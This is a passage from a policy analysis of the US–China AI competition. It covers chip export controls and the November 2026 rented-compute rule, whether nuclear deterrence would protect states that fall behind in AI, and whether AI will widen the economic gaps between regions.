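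BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026 and issued a new rule on rented compute. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to linked data centres, and to chips already installed if their use changes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Operators already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless they are for companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements. The requirement also covers the United Arab Emirates,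 with an exception for certain preapproved organisations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The limit is low for training a leading model. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would take about seven months to train Kimi K2.5 and about seven years to train GPT-5, based on Epoch AI's estimates of the computation each model required. A Chinese company might still rent chips from several unconnected data centres and stay below the limit at each. That would help it serve customers or run small experiments, but it would be less useful for a large training run, which needs its chips to work together.

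BIS will review licence applications for rentals above the limit case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the rule's effect will depend on how many it approves. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, but BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule covered rentals all along. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the new rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided.

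### Chinese chips and rare earths

China can also reduce the effect of the controls by making its own chips. Huawei designs some of the leading Chinese AI chips, and the Chinese company SMIC manufactures them. SMIC can't buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it prints the finest patterns with older machines in several passes. This costs more and produces more defective chips. China also lacks high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has restricted since December 2024.

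Qian considers the supply of advanced chips and memory the main limit on Chinese computing power. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence is more optimistic about China and doubts that American supremacy will last. He points out in The Business Times that Chinese researchers have become better at adapting models to domestic hardware. Better software gets more work out of each chip, but it does not help SMIC make more chips. Export controls may help SMIC increase production over time, because Chinese chipmakers face less competition when their customers can't buy from Nvidia.

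China can retaliate by withholding rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside cars, weapons and factory machinery. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them, and within weeks some carmakers in the United States and Europe had to stop production because they lacked magnets. In October it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to sell many products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and that it would look especially closely at uses in advanced chips. Trump and Xi met later that month. China agreed to suspend the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its own restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

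Rare earths won't help China build better models, but they let it retaliate when the United States tries to widen its lead. Within some years, both countries could lose their leverage, China's as other countries build refineries and America's as China improves its chip factories. Both therefore have a reason to use their leverage while it lasts, but also a reason to compromise, since each can currently do serious damage to the other's industry.

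### Electricity, robots, researchers and capital

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian doubts that this will give China a lead in AI, because industry consumes almost two-thirds of Chinese electricity and more power can't make up for a lack of chips. But cheap power lets China run less efficient chips at an acceptable cost. This advantage would matter much more if China solved its chip shortage while American companies were still waiting for new power stations.

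China's strength in manufacturing is similarly limited, since its 54% share of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024 does little to improve its language models. But a state needs factories to turn better designs into weapons or exports, and China might do this faster even with somewhat older AI. The United States would therefore have a smaller lead in military and economic power than it has in models. Segal also thinks China's policy of military-civil fusion speeds up the flow of commercial technology to its armed forces. In the United States, by contrast, a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons led the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk while US forces were using its model in operations in Iran.

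80,000 Hours reports that a growing number of the top AI researchers trained in China stay there to work. Those who have already left rarely return. Qian cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. Salaries at Chinese AI companies are roughly an eighth of those at leading American ones, and DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. DeepSeek has still produced models only months behind American ones with that small staff and few chips, so it would be risky to assume that hiring alone will keep the United States ahead.

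Chinese companies also have much less money. The six leading ones together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Lea thinks the Chinese industry could remain unprofitable until 2030 because of a price war among its many developers. State money could keep these companies going, but their own revenue would not pay for compute on the American scale, even without export controls.

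### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

How long a lead lasts also depends on how hard the follower tries to close it. Stokes's report for CNAS considers four interpretations of China's approach to AGI. He finds that Chinese policy is best understood as a messy, still-developing mix of all four, and he thinks AGI might never become its central goal.

Chinese companies' behaviour also suggests that China is not sprinting towards a decisive advantage. A government attempting this would probably keep its best models secret and concentrate its scarce chips in one project. In China, many companies compete for the chips, and several give their models away. The House Homeland Security Committee sees the giveaways as a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries depend on Chinese AI. If so, Beijing is competing for customers and influence, which it can do with models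 somewhat behind the frontier. Its priorities could change quickly, though, if its leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

American policymakers may treat China as a close rival regardless of what it intends. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to feel comfortable slowing down, nobody had a clear answer. She argues that many of them mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and that fear of losing would keep them pushing for a larger lead even if the current one were secure.

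### Signs that the lead is growing or closing

Since 2023, China has trailed the United States by 4 to 14 months on Epoch AI's index, so a change within this range is weak evidence about the long-term trend. The following developments would be stronger evidence if they continued over several model releases.

| What to watch | Lead growing | Lead closing |
|---|---|---|
| Delay on private and broad tests | More than 14 months | Less than 4 months |
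| Pace of the American frontier | Well above 14 index points a year, while Chinese progress stays the same | No faster than before, while Chinese progress speeds up |
| American compute relative to China's | Well above 16 times | Falling, especially because of Chinese-made chips |
| Effect of keeping American models private | Chinese progress slows | Chinese companies match the private models anyway |
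| Source of new methods | American companies keep important advances to themselves for longer | Chinese companies make advances that American ones copy |

The November 2026 chip rule will provide some evidence of how much China depends on rented compute. Existing data centre operators have until February 2027 to obtain licences, and models take months to train and test, so any effect will probably not be clear before the second half of 2027. If BIS refuses most licences and the delay does not grow, either Chinese companies can manage without the rented chips or they have found ways around the rule.

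## Whether nuclear weapons would still protect a state that falls behind

A country could fall years behind in AI and still have its nuclear weapons. If enough of them would survive an attack, the leader in AI might not dare to invade, even with a far larger economy and a better army. Otherwise, dominance becomes much more plausible. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. If AGI undermines deterrence, the paper argues, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

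### How a weaker state deters a stronger one

In RAND's 2025 collection on the AGI race, the political scientist James Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in explaining how second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a first attack, changed international politics. An army once had to defeat the enemy's forces before it could threaten the enemy's population. A nuclear-armed state can destroy cities even while losing on the battlefield, so it doesn't need to match its attacker in soldiers, money or warheads.

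Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea can deter an invasion by itself because it has nuclear weapons. Fearon compares older conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

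Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if some of them would survive it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, describe how states usually protect their weapons. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Britain uses only submarines. Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. Submarines are the hardest to find because seawater blocks radar and the ocean is noisier than they are. One submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, so an attack that misses even one submarine would probably fail.

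Killing the enemy's leaders may not prevent retaliation either. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its command was destroyed.

### Fearon's argument

AGI could end this protection by making a disarming first strike reliable or by providing a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks neither is likely, even if "AGI" includes superintelligence.

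A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at about the same time. That involves thousands of steps, each of which depends on sensors, missiles or people working as intended. If a plan needed 1,000 independent steps to work, and each had a 99.9% chance of working, the plan would succeed 37% of the time. Better planning could raise the odds for each step, but nobody could rehearse the strike against the real target or correct its faults through daily use, as operators can with an air traffic system. An AI would have to estimate the strike's chances from simulations that rely on many untested assumptions.

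The defender also has cheap ways to make the task harder, such as building decoys or moving its weapons at random. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, no intelligence can predict the choice before the order goes out. The defender can also keep its command systems off outside networks ("air-gapping") and back up its encryption with codes on paper. A cyberattack that got through would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government.

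Edward Geist of RAND goes further than Fearon, arguing that combining all the necessary sensor data may be computationally impossible, even for a superintelligent system. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist also thinks AI could improve military deception and so act as a "fog of war machine". In that case the weaker state might benefit from AI too, since it only has to create doubt.

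Fearon considers a perfect defence even less likely than a disarming strike. The attacker can add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably, and a missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

Fearon concedes he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's officers or leaders. But he thinks people can't discuss policy sensibly if they may imagine AGI having any power that physics allows. The only rational response would then be to destroy all AI research everywhere, and racing to get such powers first would make little sense because people couldn't safely trust even their own governments with them.

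He concludes that a state could become far richer than a nuclear-armed rival and still be unable to invade it safely. This gives states less reason to race at any cost, or to attack a rival's AI projects before they succeed. AGI would still help armies against states without nuclear weapons, and perhaps in fights over territory that a nuclear state does not consider vital. Even there, he guesses that it would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can detect them.

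He worries more about AGI helping individuals and small groups obtain biological, chemical or radiological weapons. He also expects more effective propaganda to make people distrust one another and their governments, which would leave societies less able to deal with dangers of any kind, including those from AI. Nuclear deterrence does little to prevent either problem, since a government may not know whom to retaliate against.

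### The case that arsenals are becoming vulnerable

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press had already argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology was making nuclear forces easier to destroy. They use "counterforce" to mean attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons. They point to more accurate weapons, better sensors and smaller arsenals.

In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center brief, puts the chance at about 90% by 2017. If an attacker aimed one warhead at each of 200 silos, about 182 would survive at the 1985 rate and about 20 at the 2017 rate. With two warheads per silo, only about two would survive at the 2017 rate, if the shots were independent. Mobile missiles are also harder to hide than in 1991, when the American-led coalition struggled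 to find Iraq's, because radar satellites, drones and ground sensors now collect far more data and computers process it faster.

Replying in letters to the newsletter Physics & Society (2018), Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald accepted the claim about accuracy but noted that only the United States and Russia kept a large share of their weapons in silos. Lieber and Press answered that other countries store mobile missiles and aircraft in hardened shelters and control them from hardened bunkers. China has since built hundreds of silos, so the claim about accuracy matters more now.

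Lieber and Press's case is weaker on submarines. Alvin Saperstein objected that they had shown no serious threat to missile submarines, and Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) raised the same objection about the American fleet in *New Era or New Error?*. Lieber and Press replied that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. This shows that submarines are not automatically safe, but not that American ones are in danger, because Soviet boats were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic.

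Carr and MacDonald also complained that Lieber and Press had listed improvements for the side that searches and none for the side that hides. Lieber and Press agreed that countermeasures can work, but expected rich countries to be much better at them. They therefore disagree with Fearon less than the titles of their papers suggest. Fearon claims that a well-prepared arsenal will survive, and Lieber and Press accept that states can still deploy one. But they think poorer nuclear states will struggle to do so, including North Korea, Fearon's main example of a weak state that is secure.

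Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly side with Fearon, but they examine each threat separately. AI could sort satellite images and greatly reduce the area in which a mobile missile might be hiding. The missile's owner could respond by hanging nets over roads, building dummy trucks or driving faster. Tracking submarines would take an enormous number of underwater sensors, some in waters where the other side could sabotage them. They also cite a possible American missile defence programme, costing $3.5 trillion over 20 years, that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

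They are least sure about cyberattacks. The American system for commanding nuclear forces has more than 150 parts, and some of them surely have flaws that an advanced AI could find. An intruder might delay retaliation long enough for other attacks to succeed. But it would have to stay inside the network undetected, and it could not test its software on the real system without seeming to start a war. Isolating these systems, as Fearon advises, can only partly solve the problem, because they must still receive warnings and send orders.

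### Why averages are a poor guide

If a state has 200 warheads and each has a 5% chance of surviving a first strike, 10 survive on average. If the attacker's defences stop 90% of those, one gets through on average. An attacker might be tempted to accept the loss of one city in exchange for victory.

But the outcome of a single war could be far from the average. If each warhead's fate is independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one lands and an 8% chance that three or more do. Their fates are probably not independent, because one error could save many warheads at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the whole strike fails and all 200 warheads survive, and a 95% chance that none do. On average, 10 still survive and one still gets past the defences, but if the strike fails, about 20 land.

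The percentages are also guesses. If 10% of warheads survive instead of 5%, and the defences stop 80% instead of 90%, the average number that land rises from one to four. A planner could be 99% sure that none would land only if each warhead had no more than about a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving the first strike and getting through the defences. To meet that standard with defences that stop 90%, the first strike would have to destroy 99.95% of the arsenal.

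Not everyone thinks an attacker needs such certainty. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI could improve tracking, accuracy and missile defence together, and that better defences would let an attacker tolerate an imperfect first strike. But according to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists believe that even a few surviving warheads would make victory meaningless. The optimists described in NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* go further and argue that a vulnerable arsenal still deters.

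Whether a leader would strike first probably depends on the alternative. It is hard to see why a leader at peace would accept even a small chance of losing several cities in order to dominate a rival, but one who already expected a nuclear attack might strike first to reduce the damage. Fearon also thinks mutual fear in a crisis is a greater danger than a planned attack. *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"* (von Hippel, 2017) quotes the former US defence secretary William Perry as saying that the real Cold War threat was always that the two sides would "blunder into a nuclear war".

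### Whether the follower has time to respond

Most of the countermeasures in Fearon's argument take time. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* objects that recursive self-improvement could put American military research years, decades or even centuries ahead before rivals adapted. Winter-Levy accepts that the important comparison is between how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast other states can protect their weapons. If military advantage comes faster, there will be periods when an arsenal is vulnerable.

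A state cannot build a continental missile shield or fill an ocean with sensors without its rivals noticing, but it could secretly use better AI to analyse intelligence it already collects. A rival's mobile missiles might then become easier to find without the rival knowing that it needed more decoys. This is a more serious problem for Fearon's argument than any claim about perfect missile defence, because the argument requires the defender to know that it should react.

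The attacker would also need time to check the AI's findings, change its plans and prepare its forces. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply believe an AI's finding that it had located every Chinese weapon. Leaders may also choose not to use an advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. That is some reassurance, though American bombs were then few and much less destructive than today's.

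Fear of a vulnerable period could make war more likely. The think tank Defense Priorities describes a worry that small nuclear states would "go early and go massively" in a crisis, before they lost their weapons. They might also let junior officers launch missiles. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a summary of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's analysis by the Bulgarian news site Fakti, says that states worried about AI attacks on their command systems might require fewer steps before a launch. France, China, Britain and the United States have all said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons (Horowitz, 2026), but a government could keep that promise and still give its human officers less time to think.

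### Which regions have this protection

China is expanding its nuclear arsenal. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected it to double its deployed warheads from about 350 to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. If each warhead still had the 5% chance of survival used in the example above, 75 of 1,500 would survive instead of 10. China can therefore offset some American progress in AI by building more missiles, which doesn't require advanced chips.

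India's smaller arsenal is meant to deter China and Pakistan. Its land-based missiles can't reach the American mainland, so they would do little to deter the United States directly. India has only a few missile submarines. If AI helped China find Indian missiles much more easily, India would have good reason to build more submarines, and Pakistan might then feel less secure.

France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons, and its missile submarines give it its own second-strike capability. Most other members rely on the United States through NATO, the Western military alliance. A promise to retaliate for an attack on an ally is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for an attack on oneself, because it means risking one's own cities for someone else's. AI could make American promises to Europe more credible if it let the United States limit the damage from Russian retaliation, but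 it could also make Washington more hesitant if it improved Russian forces. NATO also gives its European members no nuclear protection against pressure from the United States itself.

No African state has nuclear weapons. South Africa built six and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and most of the continent's governments have since joined a treaty that makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone. African states therefore lack the direct protection that Fearon describes. They would have to rely on allies, on the difficulty of occupying a hostile country, or on the leading state having little reason to invade. Occupation can be hard even for a state with far superior technology, as when the Taliban outlasted the United States in a 20-year war.

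### Pressure below the nuclear threshold

Nuclear weapons don't prevent all attacks on the states that have them. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points to Ukrainian strikes deep inside Russia, Iranian missiles fired at Israel, and the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. In each case, the attacker judged that its target would not respond with nuclear weapons. A state with much better AI could make the same judgment about a nuclear-armed rival and, for example, launch cyberattacks that do serious damage without threatening the rival's survival.

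Nuclear weapons protect a state even less against economic pressure, because a threat to start a nuclear war over chips or software would not be believable. China could not use its hundreds of nuclear warheads to stop the American chip controls, and had to bargain with rare earths instead. France's nuclear-armed submarines were no help against the June 2026 cut-off of Claude Fable 5.

Such pressure has limits. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic output of North Korea and still cannot make it give up what it considers vital. But North Korea's people have stayed very poor while its government has kept its independence. A nuclear state that fell far behind in AI could similarly remain safe from conquest while losing export markets, skilled workers and influence over other countries.

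## Whether AI will narrow or widen the economic gap between regions

A state safe from conquest can still lose influence if other economies outgrow its own. The economic gap between countries has been narrowing for about 50 years, mainly because poorer countries in Asia grew faster than rich ones. AI could speed this up by giving poor countries expert help they can't otherwise afford, or reverse it by making their cheap labour less valuable. International institutions mostly expect AI to widen the gap. Whether the gap would grow enough to upset the balance of power depends on how much AI speeds up growth, and estimates of that differ by a factor of about a hundred.

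### Cheap expertise

An AI adviser is most useful to people who have no other adviser. The EU has about 40 doctors for every 10,000 people, while sub-Saharan Africa has two or three. Even a mediocre diagnosis from a chatbot may therefore be worth more to a villager in Malawi, who often has nobody else to ask, than to a Parisian who could have seen a doctor. The same is true in places that are short of teachers or engineers. Training enough professionals takes decades, but anyone with a phone and an internet connection can get some of the same help now.

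Small trials partly support this argument. In 2024 the World Bank tested an AI tutor in Benin City, Nigeria. Secondary school pupils who used it after school for six weeks, guided by teachers, scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than pupils who didn't, a large effect for such a short programme. A trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya was less encouraging. Researchers gave some of them an AI adviser over WhatsApp, and on average their businesses did no better. Businesses that had already been doing well did about 15% better, while those that had been struggling did about 8% worse. Perhaps advice mainly helps people who can tell which suggestions to follow, in which case AI is a poor substitute for schooling.

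Language is less of an obstacle to using AI than it was. On a common test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 answered 70% of questions correctly in English and 50% in Japanese in 2023. On a harder version in 2025, GPT-5 scored 85% in English and 87% in Japanese, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft thinks better support for local languages helps explain why 12 of the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest between early 2025 and March 2026 are in Asia, including Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos. But developers have far less text to train on in Lao or Yoruba than in Japanese, so AI may improve more slowly in those languages.

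Open-weight models also keep the price of AI down, because a company in Dhaka or Nairobi pays only for the hardware and electricity to run them. They lag behind the most advanced models, but this hardly matters to a clinic that had no specialist before.

### Compute owners and cheap labour

AI can raise a poor country's productivity while much of the gain goes abroad. Suppose an insurer in Ghana spends $50,000 a year on clerks and replaces them with an American AI service that costs $30,000. If the clerks find other jobs that pay as well, Ghana's income rises by $20,000. If they find no work, it falls by $30,000, because the fee goes to California and nothing replaces the wages. An open-weight model would avoid the developer's fee, but the insurer would still pay whoever owned the chips it ran on.

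Cheap labour may also lose its value as an export advantage. Japan, South Korea and China started to get rich by exporting goods that took a lot of low-paid work. Suppose a product takes ten hours to make and costs $15 to ship. A country that pays $2 an hour can deliver it for $35, while a rich country that pays $25 an hour spends $250 making it at home. If robots cut the work to one hour, the imported product costs $17 and the home-made one $25. If they cut it to half an hour, the import costs $16 and the home-made product only $12.50. The example leaves out the cost of the robots, which would probably favour rich countries further because they can borrow at lower interest rates. Services sold online, such as India's software services, have no shipping costs, but low wages still matter less with each hour of work that AI saves.

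### The IMF, BIS and UNDP estimates

IMF economists base their estimates on how countries differ in exposure, preparedness and access. Exposure, the share of work that AI could affect, is about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging ones and 26% in low-income countries, according to *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* by the IMF's managing director, Georgieva (2024). In advanced economies, she expected AI to make workers more productive in roughly half of the exposed jobs and to reduce demand for workers in the other half. Because fewer of their people work in offices, poor countries face less disruption but also have less to gain.

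The IMF scored 125 countries on their preparedness for AI, which covers infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Singapore, the United States and Denmark scored highest, according to Global Issues' *AI Will Transform the Global Economy* (2024). The score is an imperfect guide to how much people use AI. In early 2026, Microsoft ranked Singapore second in the world for AI use, but the United States 21st and Denmark 22nd.

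In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) include all three differences in a model of the world economy, in which higher productivity in one sector changes wages, prices and trade in the others. They find that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparedness and better access to the necessary data and technology would narrow this gap but probably not close it.

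"More than twice as much" can mean a small or a very large change. If AI added 5% to output in advanced economies over ten years and 2% in low-income ones, the gap between them would grow by about 3%. A poor country could make that up by growing two percentage points faster than rich ones for a year and a half. With gains of 50% and 20%, the gap would grow by 25%. Wingender, one of the model's builders, says the size of AI's effect on productivity is highly debated, so the finding that the gap would widen is more reliable than any estimate of how much.

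The model also implies that a country that gained a lot from AI might see its share of world output at market exchange rates rise by less than its real production. Normally, productivity rises fastest in traded goods, which pushes up wages and the price of local services, so a growing country's output rises even more when converted into dollars. AI would instead have a large effect on local services, such as health care and administration, and could make them cheaper.

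The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, reached a similar conclusion by another method. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, by Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, uses data on 56 economies and 16 industries. It compares industries within countries, as a 1998 study of finance and growth did, so that a general boom or slump does not distort the result. Industries that rely on knowledge and skilled labour gain the most, and they gain more in countries that are well prepared for AI. Advanced economies benefit more because they have more of these industries and are better prepared. The finding is about the short run, and a country can change both its industries and its preparedness over a few decades.

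*The Next Great Divergence*, published by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) in December 2025, warns that without strong policies AI could widen gaps in economic performance, people's capabilities and the quality of government. In some rich economies two in three people already use AI tools, compared with about 5% in many low-income countries. Philip Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, told reporters that AI was "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries" (Khaleej Times, *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns*, 2025).

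Unequal starting points are weak evidence that AI will widen the gap, because countries also started unequally before the past 50 years of convergence. Mobile phones reached rich countries first and then spread almost everywhere. The warning about export jobs is more convincing, since AI could remove the jobs that helped many poor countries catch up. In a 2025 presentation of *The Next Great Divergence*, Schellekens himself urged humility about such forecasts, recalling that Thomas Edison had confidently expected motion pictures to end reading.

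### Who uses AI

The most detailed figures on AI use come from companies that sell AI. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It adjusts anonymous data from its own products for each country's devices, internet access and population.

The table's national figures for April to June 2026 come from Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %*, the African figures from iAfrica's *South Africa Leads Africa in Generative AI Adoption*, and the Chinese figure from The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*. All are Microsoft's estimates. A dash marks a missing figure. "Global North" and "Global South" are Microsoft's terms for richer and poorer economies.

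| Share of people aged 15–64 using AI | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| France | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| Germany | 28.6% | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| China | – | 16.4% | – |
| South Africa | 21.1% | 23.1% | – |
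| Egypt | – | 14.8% | – |
| Nigeria | – | 10.1% | – |
| Kenya | – | 8.7% | – |

The gap in AI use between North and South grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 points in the second quarter of 2026, and Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) describes it as still widening. The ratio between the two hardly changed, however, because use grew by about a quarter in both groups. Northerners were 1.75 times as likely as southerners to use AI in the first period and 1.78 times as likely in the second.

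Much of the difference in AI use is associated with internet access, which 90% of northerners and 66% of southerners have. Among internet users, about 31% in the North and 23% in the South used AI in early 2026, so northerners were only 1.3 times as likely to use it. Some of this association may come from the method, since Microsoft uses internet access to calculate its estimates. Digital skills differ about as much as internet access does. Electricity reaches 98% of northerners and 89% of southerners, but these figures include people whose supply fails every day.

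Microsoft's estimate for China is a serious weakness. The company relies mainly on data from Windows computers and its own services, and lacks consolidated data for China, Russia and Iran. Forsal's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* reports that use is much higher in official Chinese statistics and that a single visit to any of 19 AI tools counts as use. Because China has nearly a quarter of the South's working-age people, doubling Microsoft's estimate of Chinese use would raise the southern average by almost 4 percentage points and shrink the gap with the North by about a third.

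Richer countries tend to use Claude more per person, according to data from Anthropic, which makes the model and does not sell it in China. Across countries, 1% higher output per person went with 0.7% more use per person. At that rate, a country with ten times the output per person of another would use Claude about five times as much per person. In 2025, Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would suggest, and Canada 2.9 times. India is among the five countries with the most total use, but its use per person is low because its population is so large.

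Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed Anthropic's data and found that the link between income and AI use does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. This suggests that a middle-income country has more room to raise its use of AI than Anthropic's average implies. It doesn't show that income is unimportant, because a correlation often weakens when one compares only countries with similar incomes.

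People in poorer countries also use AI for different things. In Microsoft's data, they lean towards learning and acquiring skills, while people in richer countries mostly look for information and recommendations. Anthropic (2026) similarly finds that use for coursework is highest in the countries with the lowest incomes. This fits the argument for catching up, but it may only mean that students in poor countries are the first people there to try AI.

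### The spread of Chinese models

DeepSeek's strongest markets in 2025 were China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and its popularity was also surging across Africa, according to Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*. Microsoft attributes this to a free chatbot, a licence that lets anyone use the model, and help from partners such as Huawei. Microsoft sells competing products, and its data are weakest for three of those five countries. The leading American chatbots are officially unavailable in all five, so DeepSeek's success there is weak evidence of what people prefer. Its growth in Africa is better evidence that free models attract users, because most Africans could use ChatGPT instead.

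Running DeepSeek's open weights themselves would protect organisations from a cut-off like that of Claude Fable 5, but the number of people using DeepSeek's chatbot does not show how many organisations do this. Both the chatbot and the weights give users capable AI for little money, which helps poor countries catch up. China gains influence from this but not much income, because DeepSeek gives the product away.

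### How growth changes shares of world output

A region's weight changes slowly even when its economy grows much faster than others. The calculation is simplest with odds, meaning the region's share of world output divided by everyone else's. If the region grows at a continuous rate g and the rest of the world at a continuous rate h, then

odds after t years = odds today × e^((g − h)t).

A region with 25% of world output produces one-third as much as the rest of the world combined. If it grows 7 percentage points a year faster than the rest for 20 years, that ratio rises by a factor of e^1.4, about 4.06, to 1.35. Its share of world output is then 1.35/2.35, or about 57%. A region that starts with 4% and grows 4 points faster reaches about 8.5% in the same time.

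| Share today | Extra growth per year | Share after 10 years | Share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 point | 27% | 29% |
| 25% | 7 points | 40% | 57% |
| 4% | 4 points | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| 4% | 7 points | 7.7% | 14.5% |

A fast-growing leader would also hold down the share of a fast-growing follower. Suppose the leader starts with 25% of world output and grows 7 percentage points a year faster than the remaining countries, while the follower starts with 4% and grows 4 points faster than them. After 20 years, the leader would have 56% of world output and the follower only 4.9%. The follower's people could be far better off than before, but their country would have little more weight in the world economy. The starting shares are close to those of the United States and India, but these figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

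China grew about 7 percentage points a year faster than the world economy for three decades after 1980, but it was catching up from great poverty. No country already at the technological frontier has grown that much faster than the world for even one decade in modern peacetime, so a leading country could do so only if AI changed how growth works.

### Whether growth could be that fast

A simple growth model shows how AI might do this. In an ordinary economy, a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to operate them, and each extra machine adds less. If AI and robots could do all the work, as in Davidson's model, this limit would disappear. The economy would grow at a rate of

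g = s × a − d,

where s is the share of output that the country invests, a is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines, and d is the share of the machines that wears out each year. Suppose a dollar's worth of machines, including robots and chips, produces 80 cents of output a year and 10% of them wear out. A country that invests 22% of its output, roughly the American rate, grows by 7.6% a year. A country that invests 40%, roughly the Chinese rate, grows by 22%.

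A large workforce is no advantage in this model, which would be bad for India and Africa. Investment matters more than being first with AI, so China could outgrow the United States if it had equally good machines. If investors sent their money abroad, growth would depend on which countries they trusted with their factories. The model's most important assumption is that AI and robots do everything. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, and the rest was useless without it, making the rest instant and free could raise output at most tenfold before growth had to slow again.

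The economist Daron Acemoglu expects far less. In 2024 he estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the American economy and that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks. If automation cuts the cost of these tasks by about 14%, productivity would rise by 0.046 × 0.144, or roughly 0.7%, over the decade. This adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

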